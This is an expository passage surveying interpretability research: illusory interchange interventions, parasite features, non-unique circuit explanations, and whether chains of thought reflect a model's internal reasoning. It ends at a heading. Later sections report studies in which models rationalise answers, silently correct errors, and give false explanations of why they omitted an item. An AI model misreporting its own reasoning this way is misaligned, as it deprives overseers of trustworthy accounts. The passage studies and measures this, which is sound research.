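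Makelov and colleagues give a toy network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The number reaches the output through h3, while h1 is disconnected from the output and h2 is dormant. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 uses the difference in h1 to change h2, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 4 from h2 plus 1 from h3, which equals the right answer, 5, even though the swap didn't change h3.

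Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name. They used DAS to look for that position information in the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

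| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, swapping one direction had a large effect, but swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. If the MLP normally carried the position information, the full swap should have transferred it too. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. An MLP in this model has many disconnected directions because it reduces 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

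Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers who developed DAS, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They objected that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction fail. In the toy network, h3 is the direction (0, 0, 1), which splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same base and source, a swap along h3 changes the output from 1 to 5, but a swap along the remainder changes it to only 1.8.

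That result depends on leaving the remainder at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, the output becomes 5. But the test still doesn't separate the two directions, because the remainder of the illusory direction lies along the same line and also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's result. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units turns the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a similar change would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

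The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the preference measure can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so a part that shifts the preference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. The groups agree about the residual stream, where both found that a single direction changed the answer in at least 70% of cases.

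Makelov and colleagues had also found directions that made GPT-2 XL output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. Wu and colleagues' objection to this experiment is more convincing, because it fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass that test by encoding only "give the source's answer". The experiment with names avoids this problem by testing on new names and sentence templates.

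Wu and colleagues would call a genuine case of this kind a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure, not an illusion. This is reasonable if we want to know what the network could do. But a pathway is how the network got from a particular input to its answer, and a part that stayed constant across inputs can't explain why one led to "Mary" and another to "John".

### Activations the network never produces

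In the toy network, the hidden units normally have the form (x, 0, x), so (3, 2, 1) occurs only under an intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often interventions produce such abnormal activations and when this matters.

Some departures from normal activations are almost unavoidable. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, and we combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of single coordinates will produce activations outside any region of normal activations, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured the departures that three common methods, including Boundless DAS, cause in language models. With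 each method, the altered activations differed from normal ones more than normal ones differ from each other.

A departure from normal activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. In the toy network, swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5), which is as abnormal as the (3, 2, 1) produced by the illusory swap. The mismatch between h1 and h3 doesn't matter because h1 has no effect, but the illusory swap works only because h2 is no longer at its usual value of zero. Measuring how far an activation is from normal therefore isn't enough to show whether an intervention is misleading.

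Grant and colleagues describe two kinds of harmful departure. An intervention can activate a hidden pathway that happens to give the predicted answer, as in the illusion. It can also change how the network would behave in situations the experiment doesn't test. Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change that cancels out in a layer's total output doesn't affect a claim about that total, but it can invalidate a claim about one neuron's contribution.

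As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss that keeps altered activations closer to normal ones. The term reduced departures from normal activations without lowering accuracy when used with Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters. A version that applies only to the directions carrying the variable improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues call this a first step because the term reduces all departures instead of identifying the harmful ones.

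### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that can arise even when both directions are in normal use. They begin with a language model that matches verbs to subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

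Suppose the same layer also has a direction for grammatical number, where singular subjects have the value −0.5 and any positive value produces a plural verb. With the gender neuron's value written first and the number value second, "The man next to the counter" has the values (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −0.5). Copying the value along the diagonal between gender and number from the second sentence into the first adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is plural, although the gender neuron has no influence on the model.

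Real models don't need the extra neuron, because they already have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects. Sutter and colleagues call a direction that separates two groups of inputs a discriminative direction, and one that controls some aspect of the output a steering direction. A parasite feature joins a discriminative direction to a steering direction when the model itself doesn't connect them.

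Makelov and colleagues describe a special case of this illusion. In general, the discriminative direction may have a real use elsewhere, such as choosing between "he" and "she", and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. A swap can then produce an activation that is common in the model but does not occur on these inputs, which makes the fault harder to detect by looking for abnormal activations.

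Sutter and colleagues prove that such a match always exists under three assumptions. The first is that the model has a steering direction: it behaves one way when the reading along that direction is above some threshold, and the opposite way when the reading is below the negative of that threshold. The second is that a discriminative direction separates the two groups of inputs with a clear margin. The third is that the groups are compact enough that a swap between groups crosses the steering threshold but a swap within a group doesn't. The two directions also can't lie along the same line.

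For example, suppose one group reads above 3 on the discriminative direction and the other below −3, with differences of at most 0.5 within each group. On the steering direction, normal readings lie between −1 and 1, and the thresholds are at −2 and 2. A swap between groups must move the steering reading by more than 3 to be sure of crossing a threshold. The groups differ by more than 6, so a multiplier of 0.5 is large enough. A swap within a group must move the reading by less than 1 to be sure of not crossing, so the multiplier must be below 2. Any multiplier between 0.5 and 2 therefore makes the false algorithm pass on every pair of inputs.

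The theorem uses invertible linear maps, which can read along one direction, write along another and amplify the difference, whereas a rotation has to read and write along the same direction and can't amplify. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, but it requires the two groups to be much further apart relative to the steering thresholds. Standard DAS, which uses rotations, is therefore less prone to parasite features but can still find them.

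Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. After a rotation, the map could also apply a linear transformation to two of the dimensions, and they swapped one of those two. They first trained the map on the false rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the swaps strongly shifted the verb on new sentences, more than swaps along plain rotations did. In GPT2-Medium, plain rotations did about as well as the richer maps, which might mean the rotations had found parasites too.

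Unlike that rule, the algorithm in the second task was plausible. A published benchmark includes the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers by computing a carry, but researchers had failed to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations. Sutter and colleagues succeeded at layer 20 with the richer maps. When they copied the supposed carry from 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't need one, into 27 + 64 = 91, which does, the model answered 81, as the algorithm predicts.

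To check whether this was a real carry, they moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space that the map had found and plotted how the answer changed. The activations for normal problems all lay in a central region where the answer stayed the same. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the perpendicular one. In the model's normal operation, the difference between the two groups therefore did not move the activation towards either changed answer, but the swap had connected the two diagonals.

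The plot for the false gender rule had the same structure. As a control, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on a real rule, subject-verb number agreement, in pythia-1b. Singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. The same direction could both separate the inputs and change the output, as one would expect if the model uses that direction.

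They also trained maps to make the supposed carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each map worked on at least 96.6% of tests. This is perhaps the clearest evidence against the original finding, because a carry in the tens column can't add 3 to a sum. If the method would find such a connection for any amount, its success with 10 is weak evidence of how the model adds.

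Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The subspace can therefore change the answer, but addition hardly seems to depend on it. However, self-repair could be hiding some of the damage, so the small drop doesn't establish how much the model relies on the subspace.

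Llama could still represent a carry in a way that linear maps can't find. But the work on months suggests a simpler explanation for the swaps. In the same model, the MLP in layer 18 appears to produce the sum, two layers before Sutter and colleagues intervened. Their swaps may have edited a sum the model had already computed, which would explain why they could change it by 3 as easily as by 10.

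## Whether a network has only one correct description

The supposed carry in Llama-3.1-8B passed its test, although there was little sign that the model used it to add. A high score therefore doesn't always rule out other descriptions of the same network. Several descriptions might fit equally well, in which case we couldn't use the evidence to choose between them. Or, if the rules for matching are loose enough, every description might fit, and we would learn nothing from a match.

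Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria for a good explanation.

### Counting explanations in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could search almost exhaustively for explanations. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. They treated two explanations as rivals only if both had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, but named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. None of the four things they checked was unique.

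| What might be unique | What counted as a success | How many they found |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | It computes XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted | 85 |
| The reading of a circuit | Each neuron gets a logic gate that fits the gates before it | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Its steps match groups of neurons with 100% IIA | Both of the two they tried |
| The algorithm's location | The same | 159 for the two algorithms together |

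One circuit can have several descriptions, as in this invented network. Its first layer computes u = 3A + B and v = A + 3B. Its second layer computes p = u + v and q = ReLU(u + v − 4). The network outputs p − 2q, and any output above 2.5 counts as 1.

| A, B | u | v | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

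In the second layer, p is above zero when A or B is 1, and q is above zero when both are. The first layer's role depends on the threshold above which we read each neuron's value as 1. If the threshold is 2 for both neurons, u stands for A and v for B, and the second layer computes both "A or B" and "A and B". If it is 0.5 for u and 3.5 for v, u stands for "A or B" and v for "A and B", so the first layer computes both and the second only passes them on. We can also swap these roles, so that u stands for "A and B" and v for "A or B". All three readings fit all four inputs.

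An interchange intervention can distinguish the readings. Suppose we copy u from the input (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0). Now u is 1 and v is 0, so the output is 1, which counts as the answer 0. If u stands for A, this answer is correct, because A is 0 in both inputs. If u stands for "A or B", the swap should have changed the answer to 1. A similar swap of v rules out the third reading, while the first remains correct for all 16 combinations of u and v.

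However, more than one description can pass an intervention test. All 159 matches in the XOR network passed the interchange tests perfectly. Some competing descriptions may be harmless. For example, if a value passes unchanged from one layer to the next, we can swap it successfully in either place, and the two locations are just stages of one route. Descriptions that use different algorithms are harder to reconcile. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" are both correct formulas for XOR, but they have different intermediate steps.

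Méloux and colleagues then varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five and trained the networks on various logic gates. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates together reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. Large language models are much wider than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly.

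Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model give "Simba" a higher probability than "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Where replacing all 12 activations reversed the model's ranking of the two answers, replacing either of two subsets with no neuron in common was often enough to do the same. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7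 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

This counts against calling any one group of neurons *the* cause of an answer, but it is less troubling than the XOR result. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with enough combined influence could change the answer, and a single description listing each neuron's influence would cover all of these subsets. This also fits the finding that separate subsets were more common where the model's original preference was weak (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 where it was strong), although Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

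### How any algorithm can match

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second worry by proving that, under mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it.

By their definition, an algorithm matches a network if it is an abstraction-under-translation that agrees with the network on all interchange interventions. The translation consists of one alignment map per layer, an invertible function that gives each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition allows any invertible map. The proof makes five assumptions:

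1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

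Suppose a network adds numbers below 100 by looking up their sums, like the table adder, and we want to show that it carries. Since every problem produces different activations, an alignment map can make every new coordinate a code number that identifies the whole problem. If we call one of these coordinates "the carry", we can work out from it whether there is a carry, because it identifies the problem.

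Now we copy this coordinate from 36 + 59, which needs a carry, into 32 + 54, which doesn't. The result is a mixture of codes that no real problem produces. To continue the run, the map has to turn the mixture back into activations, and the definition doesn't determine which ones. We pick activations that make the network answer 96, the sum column addition gives for 32 + 54 when a 1 is carried into the tens column. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. If we do the same for every other mixture, the table adder passes every test for carrying.

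The map contains the right answer for every swap, even though the network never carried anything. The contrived interventions on M* similarly supplied the step that the circuit lacked. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments, since it also refutes definitions that require separate components and cover interventions.

The conclusion seems hard to avoid by rejecting the assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, at least if it computes with unlimited precision. A language model may be unable to produce certain tokens, which would violate the third assumption, but this seems rare. A more promising objection is that the map can be chosen too freely.

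### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows that suitable maps exist, but not that they can be found. So Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks with many layers, and measured IIA on new pairs of inputs.

They first tested a small network trained on the pairs task. With rotations, the algorithm that compares the members of each pair scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, it scored almost perfectly in every layer. Whether the comparisons seem harder to find later in the network therefore depends on which maps are used. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

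The second task was indirect object identification. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or, as in the sentence about Mary and John, ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested open models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. They also matched the algorithm, though less closely, to the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The theorem assumes that the network gets the task right, but the maps also matched the algorithm to models that can't do the task, so a match alone doesn't show that the algorithm explains how a model does it.

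The exception was the algorithm for the pairs task that only stores the first object. It scored near 50% with every map, as it had with rotations. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists here too, and the network does seem to keep the necessary information, because 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activations. The trained map wasn't powerful enough. It scored over 99% on its training data when trained on 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million.

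This may be because the network's first hidden layer squeezes together the examples that the network treats alike, which makes it hard for a map to recover the first object. Among the inputs, the closest two examples with different comparisons were about twice as far apart as the closest two with the same comparisons. In the first hidden layer, the ratio was about 20. The result is encouraging because it means that how a network works can still affect which maps researchers can learn. But Geiger, Harding and Icard go too far when they say that reversible networks could not learn the maps the theorem requires. That was true of this algorithm, but the others got near-perfect scores.

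### Limits on the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. The proof would then fail, because a linear map can't store a separate answer for each swap. The experiments give this restriction some support. As Pythia-410M learned to identify indirect objects, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't turn the intuition into an argument. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they, too, can partly learn the task themselves.

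Allowing only linear maps could also hide real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence do have such variables. The direction of a vector gives the symbol, and its size gives the symbol's position. The non-linear representation dilemma is that we may miss variables like these if we use only linear maps, but will find whatever we look for if we allow any map. Even linear maps can give false matches, because they can pick up parasite features. Sutter and colleagues still recommend trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers then check whether the pathway they find is spurious.

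We could penalise complex maps instead of banning them. Simplicity does carry some information, since an untrained Pythia-410M needed a deep map for a perfect score, but one or two layers were enough once the model had learned the task. It is hard, though, to decide how much accuracy should justify how much complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. A sensible minimum would be to run the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network, because a perfect score there shows that the map can reach it even when the network hasn't learned the task. Simplicity also doesn't solve the problem of several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single one out in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

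*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three other safeguards against contrived maps. Researchers can require separate groups of the system's own variables, penalise maps that assume away a causal influence, and change several variables together. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The first would also be restrictive for neural networks, whose features often share neurons.

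A stronger test is whether the map works on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained Pythia-410M. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. So changing the names was enough to distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. This test is the best answer to the experiments, and also to the theorem, whose map is an extreme case of overfitting. But it isn't a complete safeguard, because the parasite feature that linked a subject's gender to its verb also worked on new sentences.

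### Asking more of an explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the broad definition of implementation, under which even M* implements the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. Besides understanding the answers we have already seen, we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. An algorithm explains a system well if it helps us make these predictions.

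Their example is a child who can do the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child does it by comparing the members of each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the variable we found did not represent sameness in general.

The adders illustrate this standard. By the broad definition, the table adder carries when it adds numbers below 100. This description fits all the sums we used to build it, but if we rely on it for larger numbers, we will expect right answers where the table adder gives wrong ones.

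Some evidence suggests that descriptions of real models can pass such a test. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models, then used these variables to predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Roughly speaking, the models answered correctly when they fitted the new input into the algorithm they already used. The variables helped to predict whether the models would answer correctly, even where other methods could fail. An arbitrary map would probably not help, because it has no connection to how the model handles unfamiliar input.

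The stricter standard seems right for questions about pathways. If "the network carries" is true even of the table adder, we can't use that description to learn which pathway a network uses. But prediction is a matter of degree, and two different algorithms may predict equally well on every input anyone tries.

### When the differences matter

Some descriptions of a network differ only in notation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves which differences are only notational for one common kind of description, in which each concept corresponds to its own block of learned features. We can transform the numbers within a block in any reversible way, or move them to new positions, without breaking any match between blocks and concepts, as long as we keep track of which numbers belong to which concept. Any other reversible change breaks at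 least one possible match.

They illustrate this with two variables, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1 and each in its own block. Suppose we replace X1 with Y1, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ, and keep X2 under the name Y2. Setting X1 to 0 now means copying the current value of Y2 into Y1, which is no longer a hard intervention. Two researchers who disagree only about the coordinates inside a block therefore agree on the network's causal structure. This narrows the problem but doesn't solve it, because the theorem takes the blocks as given, and the rival explanations of the XOR network group the neurons differently.

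Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism don't expect a single best explanation of anything complicated. A biologist and a chemist can explain the same cell differently without contradicting each other, because they have different aims and leave out different details. Such differences don't account for the XOR results, since Méloux and colleagues held the aim and the way of simplifying fixed. They suggest a closer parallel in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

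Pragmatists go further and judge an explanation by whether it helps us predict or control a system. If two explanations do this equally well, they see no need to choose. Their view is easier to accept given that a perfect match shows that swapping certain neurons changes the output as a certain algorithm predicts. Two such findings can both be true of one network, and they conflict only if each is taken as the complete explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that evidence supports a class of explanations rather than a unique one. For example, if ablating a circuit changes a model's answers, this shows what the ablation does on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour depends on that circuit alone.

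Whether safety work needs a unique explanation depends on the claim. A developer who wants to suppress a behaviour needs an intervention that works, and it doesn't matter if another would work equally well. But the developer does need to know about any other groups of neurons that could produce the behaviour after the intervention disables one group.

Claims about a model's reasons require more. Suppose a developer says that a model refuses requests because they are toxic, not because they mention a demographic group. Many descriptions of the model may fit the evidence, and they can differ on which layer detects toxicity or how many neurons take part. The claim is safe as long as mentioning a group has no effect under any of them. If it has an effect under some, the developer can look for a request on which the descriptions predict different answers and test the model on it. Researchers could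 list the descriptions that fit the evidence for the XOR network and check whether they were consistent, but for a language model they can compare only the descriptions that somebody has thought of.

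## Whether a model's written reasoning shows its internal reasoning

A chain of thought describes a model's reasoning without a researcher having to think of the description first, though it may be wrong. When Claude explained after answering how it had added 36 and 59, it wrongly claimed to have carried a 1. A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and reads it while producing the answer, so the chain of thought could be more closely connected to the answer than a later explanation is.

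A chain of thought can be part of the computation, a report of it, or decoration. It is part of the computation if the answer depends on the text. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with too many steps for one pass has to write out intermediate results for later passes to use. A chain is a report if it correctly describes steps that took place in the activations. It is decoration if the model had already computed its answer and the text is unrelated to how it did so. A chain can be both part of the computation and a report of it, or only one of these. For example, the answer could depend on a chain written in a private code that a reader can't understand.

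### Changing the text or the question

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". If we cut the text off after 340 and the model still answers 408 immediately, it doesn't need the rest of the text. But it may have used that text in the original run. It may have multiplied 17 by 4 internally only because we removed the written result, much as backup heads take over when someone removes the name mover heads.

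Putting an error in the written reasoning tests more directly whether the model uses it. If we change 68 to 78 and the model answers 418, it took the number from the text. If it still answers 408, it may not be using the text, or it may have corrected the error without mentioning it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models silently corrected their own errors.

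We can also replace all of the written reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. If the model still answers correctly, it doesn't need the meaning of the words, but it may still need the extra tokens, because each one gives it another pass through its layers. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues trained models that performed just as well with dots as with written reasoning.

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought accurately reports a model's reasoning by adding a hint to the question, such as "a professor thinks the answer is 418", and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer and the chain doesn't mention it, the chain has left out a cause. If the chain mentions the hint, the model has reported that influence, but there may be others. If the answer stays the same, we learn nothing about the chain.

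*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased questions towards particular answers and found that models often gave those answers with plausible reasons that didn't mention the bias. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues truncated, paraphrased and replaced models' chains of thought on multiple-choice questions, which sometimes changed the answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length also left out some of what influenced them. The role of the written reasoning therefore depends on the model and the question.

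### Scores for three faults

Liu and colleagues developed scores for three faults. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model has its answer before it starts to reason. In encoded reasoning, the text carries information in a form that readers can't understand. In internalised reasoning, the model computes silently while it writes, and the words don't express the computation. The scores compare p, the probability of the model's original answer after its own chain, with q, its probability after a change to the chain:

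score = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

The necessity score is based on how much the probability of the answer falls when the chain of thought is left out and the model is told not to think. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. If it doesn't change, the score is 0, which suggests rationalisation. For substantivity, the chain is replaced with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task, and a score near 0 suggests internalised reasoning. For paraphrasability, another model rewords the chain. This score has the opposite sign, so a clearly negative value means the answer depended on the exact wording, as it would if the chain were written in a code.

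The formula is very sensitive to small changes near certainty. A fall in an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 0.83, almost as much as the fall from 0.9 to 0.1, although the model would still nearly always give the same answer. Single scores are therefore hard to interpret, and Liu and colleagues compare each model's scores with those of a healthy baseline.

They tested the scores on three versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, each fine-tuned to have one of the faults. For encoded reasoning, they rewrote the reasoning chains in the training data with a fixed codebook. For internalised reasoning, they paired each question with a chain about a different task. For rationalisation, they put the correct answer in the prompt and trained the model to write out the reasoning anyway. The scores distinguished the three faulty models, and signs of the faults appeared at different stages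 of training. But the rationalising model is an easy case, because it could copy its answer from the prompt. A model that works out an answer internally and then writes a justification for it might be harder to detect.

### Thoughts that a model didn't write

Hao and colleagues inserted reasoning instead of removing it. They asked three open models 50 questions whose answers almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein for "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". They began the model's chain of thought with a sentence telling it to leave that item out and giving a reason. The reason was hatred of humans in the "extreme" version and something milder in the "plausible" version, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Afterwards, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

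| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| With the extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| With the plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Model acknowledged the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Model acknowledged the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly affected the answers, so these models use their chains. However, "NO Einstein" is an instruction, and an ordinary step in a model's own reasoning may have much less influence. The experiment shows that a chain can determine an answer, but it doesn't measure how often that normally happens.

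The models' later explanations were mostly false, such as the claim that they had wanted a greater diversity of fields. One answer described an "emotionally charged instruction" in its private reasoning, so at least some of the models could read the inserted text. Hao and colleagues counted an answer as an acknowledgement only if the model gave the inserted reason and presented it as its own, so they may have missed partial admissions. They report that directions associated with sycophancy and deception were strongly active during the false explanations, but this correlation doesn't show that those directions caused the explanations.

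A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation even when the model's later account of it is wrong. Reading the original chain is a better way to learn why a model gave an answer than asking the model afterwards.

### Reasoning that is never written

Sometimes there is no chain to read. Anthropic's researchers looked for unwritten reasoning in the activations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. It works as follows:

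1. Take an activation h at some layer and position, and calculate how a tiny change in it would change the last layer's activations at that position and all later ones. The result is a matrix of rates of change, called a Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts to get one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply h by J, rescale the result and apply the model's own final matrix, W, to get a score for every token.

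scores = W × norm(J × h)

Suppose the activation h has two numbers. If raising the first by 0.1 raises the eventual score for "spider" by 0.3 on average, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers that score by 0.1, the lens vector for "spider" is (3, −1). Ignoring the rescaling, an activation of (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 for "spider". In a text about counting legs, the same activation might also promote "eight". Averaging over many texts mostly removes these context effects and leaves the general tendency to say "spider".

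An activation's J-space component is the part that a few lens vectors can reproduce. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space has meaningful content from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in activations. But the MLPs in these layers amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copies them from one position to another. The researchers compare this to global workspace theory, which explains conscious access in people by a small store of information that many parts of the brain can read. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

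To test whether models reason with these vectors, the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model had not yet worked out the answer at those layers, so the swap probably did not work just because the vector for "ant" contained some "6".

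The researchers also represented the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each representation into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part, which accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they held the J-space fixed. This is better evidence than a high score from distributed alignment search, because nobody had fitted the lens vectors to give the predicted answers. The vectors come from ordinary text, so they are less likely to be parasite features, although a swap can still produce abnormal activations.

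Unwritten reasoning can have several steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

Some of what a model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the model has two routes for the same fact, and the swap disrupts only one. A model can therefore correctly report that a passage is in Spanish without describing the route it uses to write Spanish.

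### What the lens adds to the written text

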